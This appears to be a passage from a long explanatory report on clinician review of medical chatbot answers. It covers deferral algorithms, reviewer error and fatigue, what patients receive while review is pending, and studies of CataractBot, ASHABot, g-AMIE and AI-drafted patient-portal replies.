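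Low regret only means that the algorithm performs nearly as well as the best fixed policy, which is not always safe for patients. With the costs in this test, the best policy could never use a threshold above 69%, so it released every unanimous answer from Qwen3-4B, although 21% of them were wrong. A hospital would need to set a much higher error cost and have enough staff to review the additional questions.

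In a separate test on the medical questions with Qwen3-4B, ignoring the queue did no harm when experts finished every review before the next question arrived. Regret was 113 for KL-PBD and 158 for the method that ignored the queue, but the whole difference came from their different safety margins. When experts completed a review in only one round in five, regret was 66 for KL-PBD and about 10,000 for the other method.

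### When the experts are sometimes wrong

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always give the right answer. In the tests, the exam's answer key played that role. Real clinicians make mistakes, and this changes the decision about which questions to send. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, start from the rule that a system should defer only if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Adding the cost of review gives:

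Error cost × (expert's accuracy − chatbot's accuracy) > marginal cost of review

Suppose reviewers in the worked example catch 30% of errors and never make a correct answer wrong. Reviewing an answer then saves 10.5 (100 × 0.35 × 0.30) in the 65% band and 3 in the 90% band. If a review costs 5, only the 65% band is worth sending. If a backlog raises the cost to 20, neither band is worth sending, and the best policy by this calculation is to review nothing. A hospital that assumed perfect reviewers would send both bands at a cost of 5 and only the 65% band at a cost of 20.

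*Calibrated Evidence Inference* shows that sending too many answers to a weak reviewer can lower accuracy. In that paper, a small model was right 92.7% of the time on its own. When it sent its least confident 10% of answers to a larger model, the combined accuracy rose to 93.4%. When it sent half, the combined accuracy fell to 87.7%, because the larger model was right only 87.5% of the time and replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

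Human reviewers' mistakes also lower overall accuracy. *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* describes a chatbot that marks uncertain cases as "pending review". With 53.6% of cases sent to a counselor who was always right, overall accuracy reached 100%, so the model made no errors on the rest. If the counselor were right 90% of the time, sending the same cases would give an overall accuracy of about 95%. At 80%, it would be about 89%.

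Mistaken reviews also distort the system's accuracy estimates. If reviewers overlook 70% of errors, the 90% band will appear to be 97% accurate and the 65% band 89.5%. With a threshold of 95%, KL-PBD would eventually stop flagging the 90% band. KL-PBD is conservative when it has few reviews, but this would not prevent the problem, because more reviews of the same kind would only reinforce the wrong estimate. The hospital needs an independent measure of how often its reviewers are right.

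A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 83% to 72% over a morning. Their own system tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and sends fewer cases when the expert makes more mistakes. It did better than methods that assume constant accuracy, but the tests used simulated experts.

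*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models accuracy as a curve that rises briefly as the reviewer warms up and then falls with each case. The software learns to reserve the reviewer for hard cases, while keeping the workload between a minimum and maximum that the designers set. These experiments also used simulated experts. If real reviewers tire in this way, each extra flag not only takes time and adds delay but also makes the reviewer slightly more likely to miss an error in every later case that day.

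## What patients receive while review is pending

A patient whose question goes to a clinician often has to act before the clinician answers. For example, someone who asks at breakfast whether they can swim that day will have decided long before the clinician reads the question. The chatbot's first reply can therefore matter as much as the clinician's answer.

### Four replies to the same question

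Suppose a patient asks, ten days after cataract surgery, whether they can go swimming. The chatbot could reply in four ways.

| Reply | Example | If the patient acts before the review |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | "You can swim two weeks after surgery. A doctor has not checked this yet." | They follow the answer, right or wrong |
| General safety advice | "Keep water out of the eye until your surgeon replies." | They take a precaution that suits almost everyone |
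| Request for more detail | "Do you have any pain or redness, and are you still using drops?" | They have no advice yet and use their own judgment |
| Notice that a clinician will respond | "Your surgeon will reply by 6 pm." | They use their own judgment or ask someone else |

A wrong provisional answer can harm a patient who acts on it before a clinician reviews it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites research in which 5% to 13% of answers, depending on the chatbot, could have harmed patients or caregivers who acted on them. Patients are unlikely to spot such answers. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 300 participants could not reliably tell AI-generated medical answers from doctors' answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports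 that a language model's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady. A provisional answer should therefore name any step that has to wait for the review, for example "Do not stop your drops until a doctor has confirmed this".

General safety advice offers a precaution instead of answering the exact question. Clinicians can write it in advance, as experts did for MATRI's emergency replies. A patient who follows it usually gives up little, perhaps a few days of swimming. But advice that suits almost everyone can be wrong for a few. The CataractBot user who asked about anaesthesia told Ramjee and colleagues that even a general reply would have helped, such as that 99% of the hospital's cataract operations use a local anaesthetic. That would reassure most patients,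 but one of the few due to have a general anaesthetic might then eat breakfast before the operation, which is dangerous.

A request for more detail is useful because patients often don't know which facts matter. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of people's health conversations with chatbots, describes a patient who asked how to lower a lab result and mentioned only later that a clinician had said it was genetic and untreatable. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports on a study in which about half the mistakes seemed to result from users leaving out symptoms or other information.

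*PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chatbots on simulated users, suggests asking a few targeted questions after briefly explaining why they matter. In one of its eye cases, GPT-6 Sol did what the patient asked but never obtained some of the missing history. A more forthcoming version of the same patient volunteered that they had uncorrected long-sightedness. Patients may take a follow-up question as a sign that nothing is urgent, or may not answer it. The message should say that a clinician will see their original question whether or not they reply.

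A notice that only says a clinician will respond avoids the risk of giving wrong medical advice. Google's research system g-AMIE similarly withholds individual advice until a clinician approves it. This is safe when the patient can safely wait, as with the swimmer, who can stay out of the pool for another day. But a patient who is unsure about drops due every two hours has to use them or miss a dose. With only a notice, that patient has to guess, search online or phone the hospital.

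Whichever reply a service chooses should include the expected wait, the warning signs that mean the patient should stop waiting, and where to go if they appear. For the swimmer, a notice might add: "If you have severe pain or your sight gets worse, go to the emergency desk now. Do not wait for this reply." Clinicians should write these warnings rather than leave the model to judge how long a patient can safely wait. Riddle reports that, according to the researcher Nadkarni, a chatbot both overestimated and underestimated the safe waiting time in complicated cases.

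### CataractBot's 24 weeks at Sankara Eye Hospital

The fullest record of provisional answers in use comes from CataractBot. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 24 weeks of its message logs. Staff registered 550 people, and 318 of them sent at least one message. These were 154 patients and 164 attendants (relatives or others who accompany patients). They sent 1,268 medical questions, 529 logistical questions and 195 pieces of small talk, for a total of 1,992 messages. Five doctors and two patient coordinators checked the answers.

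A coordinator registered each user, had them ask a trial question and explained the icons. The chatbot then worked as in the hair-washing example, with doctors checking medical answers and coordinators checking logistical ones. Users got an unverified answer in about nine seconds. If no one had checked it after three hours, the software brought in a second expert, and after six hours it reminded both. At 8 am, noon and 4 pm, it sent the experts a list of every question that had waited longer than six hours.

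Verification took an average of 160 minutes, with a standard deviation of 135. The software escalated 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones, so more than half were still unchecked after three hours. If both sets of figures are right, the experts checked many of the other answers quickly. Telling patients that verification often takes more than three hours would have been more honest than quoting the average.

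Experts took an average of 163 minutes to reject an answer and, on average, another 1.6 minutes to supply a correction. Patients therefore rarely waited long for a correction after learning that an answer was wrong, but by then they had usually had the wrong answer for hours.

*Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed breakdown of the verdicts. The totals and the last two rows below are calculated from the two papers' counts.

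| | Medical | Logistical |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sent to experts | 1,268 | 529 |
| Approved as accurate and complete | 1,065 | 282 |
| Rejected | 195 | 124 |
| No verdict | 8 | 123 |
| Approved, as a share of answers with a verdict | 84.5% | 69.5% |
| Approved, as a share of all answers | 84.0% | 53.3% |
| Rejected but never corrected | 8 | 10 |

The published approval rates, 84.52% for medical answers and 69.46% for logistical ones, exclude answers without a verdict. Including those answers would make little difference to the medical rate but would lower the logistical rate to about 50%.

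Sachdeva and colleagues report that 1.26% of medical questions and 25.14% of logistical ones remained unverified. The counts show that these figures include the 18 answers that experts rejected but never corrected. Those users learned that their answer was wrong and that a correction would follow, but they never received one.

Most rejected medical answers were incomplete rather than false. About two-thirds of the doctors' corrections added information, and about 8% changed a fact, often to match the doctor's preference. For example, the chatbot told one user that the patient could eat their regular diet after surgery, but a doctor advised against oily food because it can cause coughing and strain the eyes.

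The researchers found only five hallucinations. In one, a patient wrote just "Reports?" and the chatbot replied that the surgical team already had the patient's test results. A patient who believed this might not have checked whether the results had arrived.

### Why questions about one patient's case went unanswered

Coordinators left nearly a quarter of logistical answers without a verdict, while doctors left fewer than 1% of medical answers without one. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute most of the missing logistical verdicts to a surge on the day before surgery, when families wanted to know when to come in and 38% of all logistical questions arrived.

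CataractBot had no access to the surgery schedule, so it replied to questions about timing by saying that it did not know. One attendant asked when to come to the hospital, got no answer, and then tapped nine of the chatbot's suggested questions, including one asking for the inpatient department's phone number. Repeated questions like these gave the coordinators more to check.

The researchers also point to incentives to explain why experts ignored some questions. When a doctor corrects general advice about food, the hospital can add the correction to the knowledge base, and the chatbot can use it for other patients. An answer to "When is my surgery?" helps only one family and doesn't reduce the coordinator's future work. This explanation is plausible, but the study relied on message logs, which don't record why experts left questions unanswered.

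Some experts tried to get the missing facts by asking patients to repeat unclear questions or send their hospital identification number. CataractBot could not handle multi-turn conversations, so when patients sent what the expert had asked for, it again replied that it did not know. A service that asks for more detail has to attach the patient's reply to the original question and send both to the clinician.

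Coordinators were also less likely to respond when the chatbot had given no answer. They ignored 37% of the logistical questions to which it had replied "I don't know", compared with 19% of those it had answered. Many users who were told "I don't know" therefore got no answer from a person either.

Sachdeva and colleagues suggest connecting the chatbot to the hospital's patient management system, which would let it answer such questions itself but would also give it access to private records. They also propose sending patients information before they ask. A message the day before surgery with the scheduled time could prevent many of the questions.

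### What the doctors' approval measures

The 84.52% approval rate may overstate how many of the medical answers were correct. Doctors saw the chatbot's answer before they judged it, and they could approve it with one tap but had to type a correction to reject it. A busy doctor therefore had a reason to approve a passable answer.

Reviewers also differed in what they approved. One doctor approved advice to wait ten days after surgery before washing the hair, and another changed the same advice to two weeks. Experts redirected 112 questions, mostly from doctors to coordinators. The researchers examined 60 of these and found that the chatbot had classified all 60 correctly. Doctors were delegating simple medical questions, such as what to eat before surgery, to coordinators.

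Doctors approved 32 "I don't know" replies as accurate and complete and rejected 83 others. The approved replies may have been correct, but they did not answer the patients' questions. That leaves 1,033 of the 1,268 medical questions (81.5%) for which doctors approved an actual answer.

Approval rose from 65.6% of all answers in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four, as the hospital added corrections to the knowledge base. Part of that rise may have come from the chatbot learning to repeat what these doctors preferred. The study also had no control group, so it can't show whether patients were better informed than if they had phoned the hospital.

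A more independent test has experts write their own answers from scratch. ASHABot, the chatbot for community health workers, was tested this way before its field trial. Doctors, community health officers and nurse-midwives each answered 50 questions, and a language model compared their answers with the chatbot's. *ASHABot* reports an accuracy score of 88% against the doctors' answers and 96% against the nurse-midwives'.

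These scores are generous, because an answer that contradicted the expert still earned a third of the points, and the comparison excluded answers whose accuracy could not be determined. The published averages and spreads are consistent with about 4 contradictions in 22 comparable answers for doctors and 1 in 17 for nurse-midwives. With so few answers, the difference could be due to chance, but the choice of expert may affect how accurate a chatbot appears.

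### Trust, delay and correction in the pilot

An earlier pilot of CataractBot, involving 49 patients and attendants, four doctors and two coordinators, included interviews, which can capture how people felt about waiting in a way that message logs can't. Many users' trust depended on the green tick that marks a verified answer. One attendant told Ramjee and colleagues that trust "only came when I saw the green tick mark". Users understood the icons, but the tick was easy to overlook, so the separate message announcing the doctor's verdict mattered.

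People were willing to wait when their question was not urgent, and several said they understood that the doctors were busy. The designers sent provisional answers partly to keep patients from searching online, but when the question was urgent, some still searched Google to check the answer while they waited. When the chatbot said it did not know, they also asked friends and family.

In the pilot, experts also took longer to correct wrong answers (191 minutes on average) than to approve right ones (151 minutes), perhaps because they put off the cases that needed typing. There was almost no difference in the larger deployment, so the effect may have been specific to the pilot's small group of experts.

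Corrections made the final answers more trustworthy, but four participants said they trusted the chatbot's unchecked answers less after an expert had corrected one. Some of that caution is reasonable, since experts rejected 29% of the answers in the pilot. A correction can also show that the chatbot worried someone needlessly. It told one attendant that coughing on the day of surgery was dangerous because it raises eye pressure, and the doctor then said that coughing was fine.

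Ramjee and colleagues suggest that a service for high-risk care, such as cancer treatment, might send only verified answers. They call for a study comparing this approach directly with sending provisional answers first.

The doctors said the extra work was manageable, but their habits help explain the delays. One turned on mobile data only during breaks. Another had more than 5,000 unread WhatsApp messages and followed only the important groups. Doctors were also uneasy about leaving a written record, and one said they had to be "very lawyer-like" in their replies.

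The senior surgeon who managed the knowledge base missed an extra digit in a hospital phone number and approved it, and the chatbot gave the number to three people before anyone fixed it. The same mistake in a message about where to call in an emergency could be far more serious.

### ASHABot and the nurse-midwives' consensus

ASHABot sends health workers provisional answers only when its knowledge base covers the question. Otherwise, it sends a notice that it does not know the answer, will check with a team of nurse-midwives and will "get back to you soon". If the question was a voice message, the notice includes the software's transcription, so the worker can ask again if a word is wrong.

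The developers chose to consult several nurse-midwives because each has only 18 months of training. The software messages them to check whether they can take the question, and those who agree can reply by text or voice. GPT-4 then discards greetings and irrelevant replies and counts the rest. If fewer than three remain, there is no consensus, and the software contacts more nurse-midwives. If at least three remain and they don't conflict, GPT-4 merges them into one short answer. If they conflict, it counts the votes for each version of the disputed fact and keeps the most common one. A tie on any disputed fact blocks the whole answer.

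The developers' instructions to GPT-4 include an example about a payment for helping with sterilization. Four nurse-midwives put the amount at 600 rupees and one at 700, but two say the money arrives within one month and two say two months. Because of this tie over timing, the health worker gets no answer, not even the amount that most of the nurse-midwives agreed on.

In other cases the rule requires little agreement, because the version with the most votes wins even without a majority. Two nurse-midwives who agree can outvote two others who each say something different. GPT-4 is also instructed to leave out minority views and any mention of conflict, so the health worker isn't told that the experts disagreed.

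In the 107-day trial, 20 health workers asked 1,612 clinical questions, and ASHABot had no answer to 264 of them. The 15 nurse-midwives sent an average of 2.28 replies per question, fewer than the three needed for a consensus. Only 19 of the 264 questions (7.2%) ever received a consensus answer. Individual replies took an average of 31 hours, and consensus answers took 59. Accepting a single nurse-midwife's reply would probably have produced many more answers, but it would have removed the protection against one person's mistake. Many of those replies would still have arrived too late.

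The nurse-midwives gave several reasons for ignoring questions. They were not paid for the work, and some found the questions too basic. They worried that a wrong answer would be held against them, and some ignored a question rather than admit on record that they did not know. Many questions also lacked essential details, such as whether a medicine dose was for a mother or a newborn, and the nurse-midwives had no way to ask for them through ASHABot. One nurse-midwife declined to say how long a pregnant woman could safely walk because the answer depends on whether the pregnancy is high-risk.

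CataractBot's doctors, by contrast, received questions from their own patients and gave a verdict on almost every medical answer. The services differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that personal responsibility was the reason. A shared pool may still make it easier for clinicians to leave a question to someone else, and a few nurse-midwives felt less individually liable because the software combined their replies.

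The health workers generally trusted ASHABot more because it admitted when it did not know. If a question was urgent, they looked elsewhere. One worker asked about accidentally giving infants too much iron syrup, got no answer from the chatbot and went to a community health officer, who said an extra drop or two would do no harm. Another asked three times which hospitals offered free treatment under a government scheme, then sent people to the two hospitals she already knew. A service could set a deadline for each question and tell users when it passes without an answer, so they know to stop waiting.

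## How clinicians review answers and which errors they miss

When a patient's question reaches a clinician, the clinician still has to notice any errors in the chatbot's answer. Whether they do depends on what the screen shows and how carefully they read when they are busy and the drafts are usually fine.

### What the reviewer needs on screen

A reviewer who sees only the draft answer can judge whether it sounds right, but a language model's wrong answers usually sound right too. Showing the reviewer other information makes particular mistakes easier to find.

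| On the screen | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The patient's original message, beside any translation | Notice that "I missed my drops" became "I finished my drops" |
| Relevant records, such as the date of surgery, medicines and allergies | Notice that generally sound advice is wrong for this patient |
| The draft answer | Check the exact words the patient has read or will read |
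| The passages behind the draft | See whether the model misread a document or the document is out of date |
| The reason for the flag | Start with the part most likely to be wrong |
| Buttons to approve, edit, reject or contact the patient | Ask for a missing fact instead of guessing |

CataractBot's review screen leaves out the hospital record. It also gives no reason for a flag, because every medical answer goes to a doctor.

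A service that flags only some answers should give a specific reason for each flag. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) lists warning signs that could trigger a review, including unsupported citations, agreement with an unsafe premise, and answers that change when the model repeats the task. A label like "low confidence" doesn't help reviewers much, whereas a reviewer who reads "five attempts gave three different waiting times" knows to check that number first.

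### How g-AMIE prepares a case

Google's research system g-AMIE (guardrailed Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text and leaves all individual advice to a physician, who reviews the case later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's three agents, which are cooperating programs built on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

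The first agent takes the patient's history. It asks about the main complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family, and updates a summary before each reply. Once it has enough information for a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help tell them apart. It then gives the patient its summary to correct, invites questions, and explains that a physician will see the conversation.

The second agent, the guardrail, checks every reply for individualized medical advice before the patient sees it. Such advice is either a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a treatment, test or referral. If the guardrail finds any, it rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts. Instructing the first agent not to give this advice would not be enough, because worried patients press for answers and a model trained to be helpful may provide them. When one patient actor asked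 whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it understood the worry but could not discuss specific possibilities.

The third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical note with four parts: subjective (the patient's account), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan (the next steps). It writes the parts in that order so that it records the facts before interpreting them. It then drafts a message to the patient.

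Google designed the review screen with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The reviewing physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. The conversation lets the physician check the note for errors. In one case, g-AMIE left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of the note and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who checked the conversation could have found the missing symptom.

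### The 60-scenario simulation

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in a randomized simulation. Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold individual advice and write a SOAP note. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and another 19 physicians rated the results.

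| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning-sign symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favorably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

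In the six conversations where g-AMIE may have given advice, the rater was never certain that it had. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Only one rater judged each conversation in this study, and people disagree about such cases. When three raters labeled 1,309 turns from earlier AI conversations, their agreement was 80%.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation did in an earlier AMIE study. The comparison was not randomized, so differences between the two studies may explain some of the saving. Reviewers declined to send g-AMIE's message in 6.7% of scenarios. If each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third.

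The reviewers' edits lowered the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 21.7% of scenarios (13 of 60) and raised it in 6.7% (4 of 60). Their edits raised the quality of the two human groups' diagnoses in 20% and 16.7% of scenarios. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression toward the mean may explain part of the difference, since a good note has more room to get worse than to improve. The reviewers also had no special training, and some edited with billing or other readers in mind, which the raters may not have valued.

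Measures of diagnostic quality also leave out some of the benefit of review. The physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and often added tests or more urgent care. Even so, the raters thought the reviewer had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. To find out whether its reviews help, a hospital should therefore have someone grade both the draft and the edited version without knowing which is which.

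In interviews, the reviewers said the choice between sending a message and requesting a consultation was too narrow. They wanted to contact the patient directly, for example to ask for one missing fact. They also found the work tiring. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than those written by humans and took slightly longer to review, and many edits only shortened them.

The comparison groups provide little evidence of how well human clinicians practice. Google designed the workflow around an AI system, and the clinicians had no training in it. Physicians usually form and discuss a diagnosis while they take a history, so the ban on giving advice may have disrupted their reasoning. The clinicians also worked only by text and wrote their notes without AI help. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants had medians of eight and six years of experience, compared with 4.5 for the physicians.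 No group of physicians practiced in their usual way, so the study cannot show whether g-AMIE with later review is better than an ordinary appointment.

### Live supervision at Beth Israel

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later test of a version of AMIE with 100 real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, but physicians watched the conversations live. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss at the appointment.

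A physician watched every chat through a shared screen and could stop it because of a risk of harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress, potentially harmful advice, or a request from the patient. The physician then spoke with the patient to correct any errors. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, but with a sample that size, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

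The supervisors did step in with remarks three times. Once they asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once they explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and once they corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. With delayed review, the two remarks about emergencies might have come hours later. But live supervision occupies a physician for the whole conversation, so it saves the physician no time and suits a safety trial better than a routine service. Vedadi and colleagues mention a compromise at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate each chatbot reply within 15 minutes.

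The Boston study also included a form of delayed review, in which the clinic sent each patient's clinician a transcript and summary before the appointment. Clinicians said in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%) that they had not had a chance to read either. A system that depends on later review has to record whether the clinician opened the case, not only that the software delivered it.

### The faulty drafts that physicians sent

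In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians removed errors from AI-drafted replies before sending them. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages that came with an AI draft, and four of the drafts contained errors.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. The catch rate of one-third is close to the 30% assumed in the earlier worked example.

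The study had no control group of physicians who wrote their own replies or reviewed a colleague's drafts, so it can't show how many errors physicians missed because of the AI draft. Some physicians might have left out the same warning if they had written the reply themselves.

Nothing in the simulation marked the faulty drafts as doubtful, so the messages also resembled a queue in which clinicians check everything. Reviewers could be more careful with a flagged answer because they know the system has found a problem. Errors should also be more common among flagged answers, which gives reviewers more practice at finding them. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, describes automation complacency as poor monitoring that is especially likely when a system is highly reliable. By that account, a reviewer who finds an error in every third answer should stay more alert than one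 who finds an error in every fiftieth.

A flag could also make reviewers less careful. If most flagged answers turn out to be correct, they may learn to dismiss the flags. If the flag points to the dose, they may check the dose and overlook a dangerous drug interaction. Clinicians who see both flagged and unflagged answers may treat the lack of a flag as a sign that an answer is safe. Biro and colleagues' results don't show which effect would be stronger.

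### Writing, editing and instructing

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-assisted answers with unaided ones, which the simulation did not do. Nine doctors at Sankara Eye Hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Doctors wrote one answer to each question from scratch, produced another by editing a GPT-4o draft, and produced a third by telling GPT-4o what to change. Other doctors in the group then rated the answers without knowing how they had been produced.

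| | Written from scratch | Draft edited directly | Draft changed by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the doctor changed | Not applicable | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time, all answers | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time, changed drafts only | Not applicable | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Answers based on drafts were rated more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those the doctors wrote themselves, which were often too short. When asked whether a patient needed complete rest after surgery, one doctor wrote that bed rest was not recommended and that the patient could resume daily activities, but did not mention any precautions. So a reviewer who misses errors in a draft may still send a better answer than they would have written in a hurry.

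The doctors corrected some clear mistakes. One draft said that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, although surgeons use needles for some steps. Another advised six hours without food, when two are enough under local anaesthesia. But the doctors often left drafts unchanged when they had smaller disagreements. One kept advice to wait a week before washing the hair, although he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong". Another doctor worried that the drafts were changing how doctors think.

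These small concessions matter more in a system that reuses approved answers. If a doctor approves "one week" to save time, the hospital may record it as medical consensus, and later reviewers will see that a doctor has already approved it.

The published averages imply that doctors spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, close to the 15 to 20 seconds that a CataractBot doctor estimated for a review. In that time, a doctor could read the question and a draft of about 60 words, but could hardly check a source or a patient's record.

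Doctors took longest when they changed a draft by giving instructions. They gave an average of 2.6 instructions for each answer they changed, and as many as seven, partly because they made one change at a time. CataractBot uses a similar method, but the doctor gives only one correction and never sees the revised answer. The repeated instructions in this study suggest that doctors would often not approve the first revision, so showing them the final wording would be safer for serious questions.

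### Omissions and shared mistakes

Clinicians are better at avoiding bad drafts than at repairing them. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated checker that compares drafts with a detailed list of error types. The drafts that clinicians chose to use averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 without that selection. Clinicians would still need to find 27 errors in every 100 drafts while editing.

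Omissions are especially hard to find because a reviewer can agree with every sentence in an answer and still not notice a missing warning or question. To notice it, the reviewer has to think about what a good answer would contain. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies to patients, compared with 2% for models without special instructions or training. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The AI draft discussed adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

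Reviewers also miss errors that they would have made themselves. Amoei and colleagues show how a hospital could measure this overlap. Clinicians and the model assess the same cases separately, and the hospital counts how often both are wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be:

Expected shared errors = clinician's error rate × model's error rate

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases. If both are wrong in 15, their errors overlap about twice as much as chance would predict. Even a clinician whom the model never influenced would then be wrong on 15 of the model's 75 errors, or one in five, and could not correct them.

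The audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital reject a model if the overlap between its errors and the clinician's is more than 1.2 times the expected level. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts determine the right answer for that many cases. A smaller audit could still show which topics produce the most shared errors, and the hospital could send questions on those topics to a specialist.

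### Measured time and perceived burden

Most evidence on the effort of reviewing AI text comes from tools that draft replies for clinicians, which hospitals adopted to reduce clinicians' workload. This evidence covers the time that software records, the burden that clinicians report, and the amount of text they change.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early pilot at Stanford that followed 162 clinicians for five weeks in the summer of 2023. On average, clinicians used 20% of the drafts available when they replied. Neither reading time nor writing time changed significantly, and the average reply took about 12 seconds longer than before. But among the 73 clinicians who answered surveys before and after the pilot, the average mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and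 work exhaustion also fell.

Using the drafts can explain only part of that improvement, because the average clinician used just 8.6 of them in five weeks. Some may have found it easier to start a reply with a draft in view, even if they didn't use it. But fewer than half of the clinicians answered both surveys, and there was no control group, so enthusiasm for a new tool or a quieter month could also have lowered the scores. The pilot used GPT-4, and newer models may write more useful drafts.

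*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a larger study at NYU Langone Health in New York, used software logs to study 75 healthcare staff from October 2023 to August 2024. The staff used 19.4% of the drafts they saw, and improvements to the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the study included more than 55,000 patient messages. The median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one.

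That is a saving of 24 seconds on about one reply in five. It would disappear if seeing an unwanted draft added more than about six seconds to each of the other replies. The software also wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so they may have used them mainly for easy questions, which would have been quicker to answer anyway.

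In the Dutch hospital study described earlier, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, physicians started 529 replies from a draft but kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in only 227. Those 227 replies took a median of 153 seconds, compared with 157 for replies started from a blank page and 171 for replies where physicians discarded nearly all of the draft. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but the 14 seconds physicians lost when they discarded a draft is more than the 4 seconds they saved when they used one.

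Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth estimated editing instead of observing it. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians, used 144,000 of them to train models, and built three test sets with a total of 700 messages. For each test message, a language model compared an AI draft with a clinician's reply and calculated:

Edit score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

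Precision here is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. A score of 1 means no edits are needed. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with added guidance, had an average precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and a score of 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages. The researchers interpret that score as a 26% reduction in editing.

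When one clinician's reply served as the draft for another clinician, the score was only 0.24. By this measure, a competent colleague's answer would need about as much rewriting as the AI's. The score therefore reflects differences in style and judgment as well as errors, and a low score doesn't mean a draft is unsafe.

Dartmouth's announcement says that physicians may take longer to edit AI replies than to write their own. The study did not measure editing times, because no clinician edited the drafts for real patients, and Dartmouth leaves that to future work. Sharma and colleagues did measure them, with less pessimistic results. Doctors took about as long to edit a draft directly as to write an answer, and saved time whenever they left the draft unchanged. Unchanged drafts carry a risk, though, because the doctor may have barely checked them.

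Perceived effort can be misleading here too. The eye doctors rated changing a draft by instruction as the least demanding method, although it was the slowest when they had changes to make. A hospital that chooses a review screen based only on clinicians' preferences could end up with longer reviews, so it should also measure time and missed errors.

### Remedies for automation complacency

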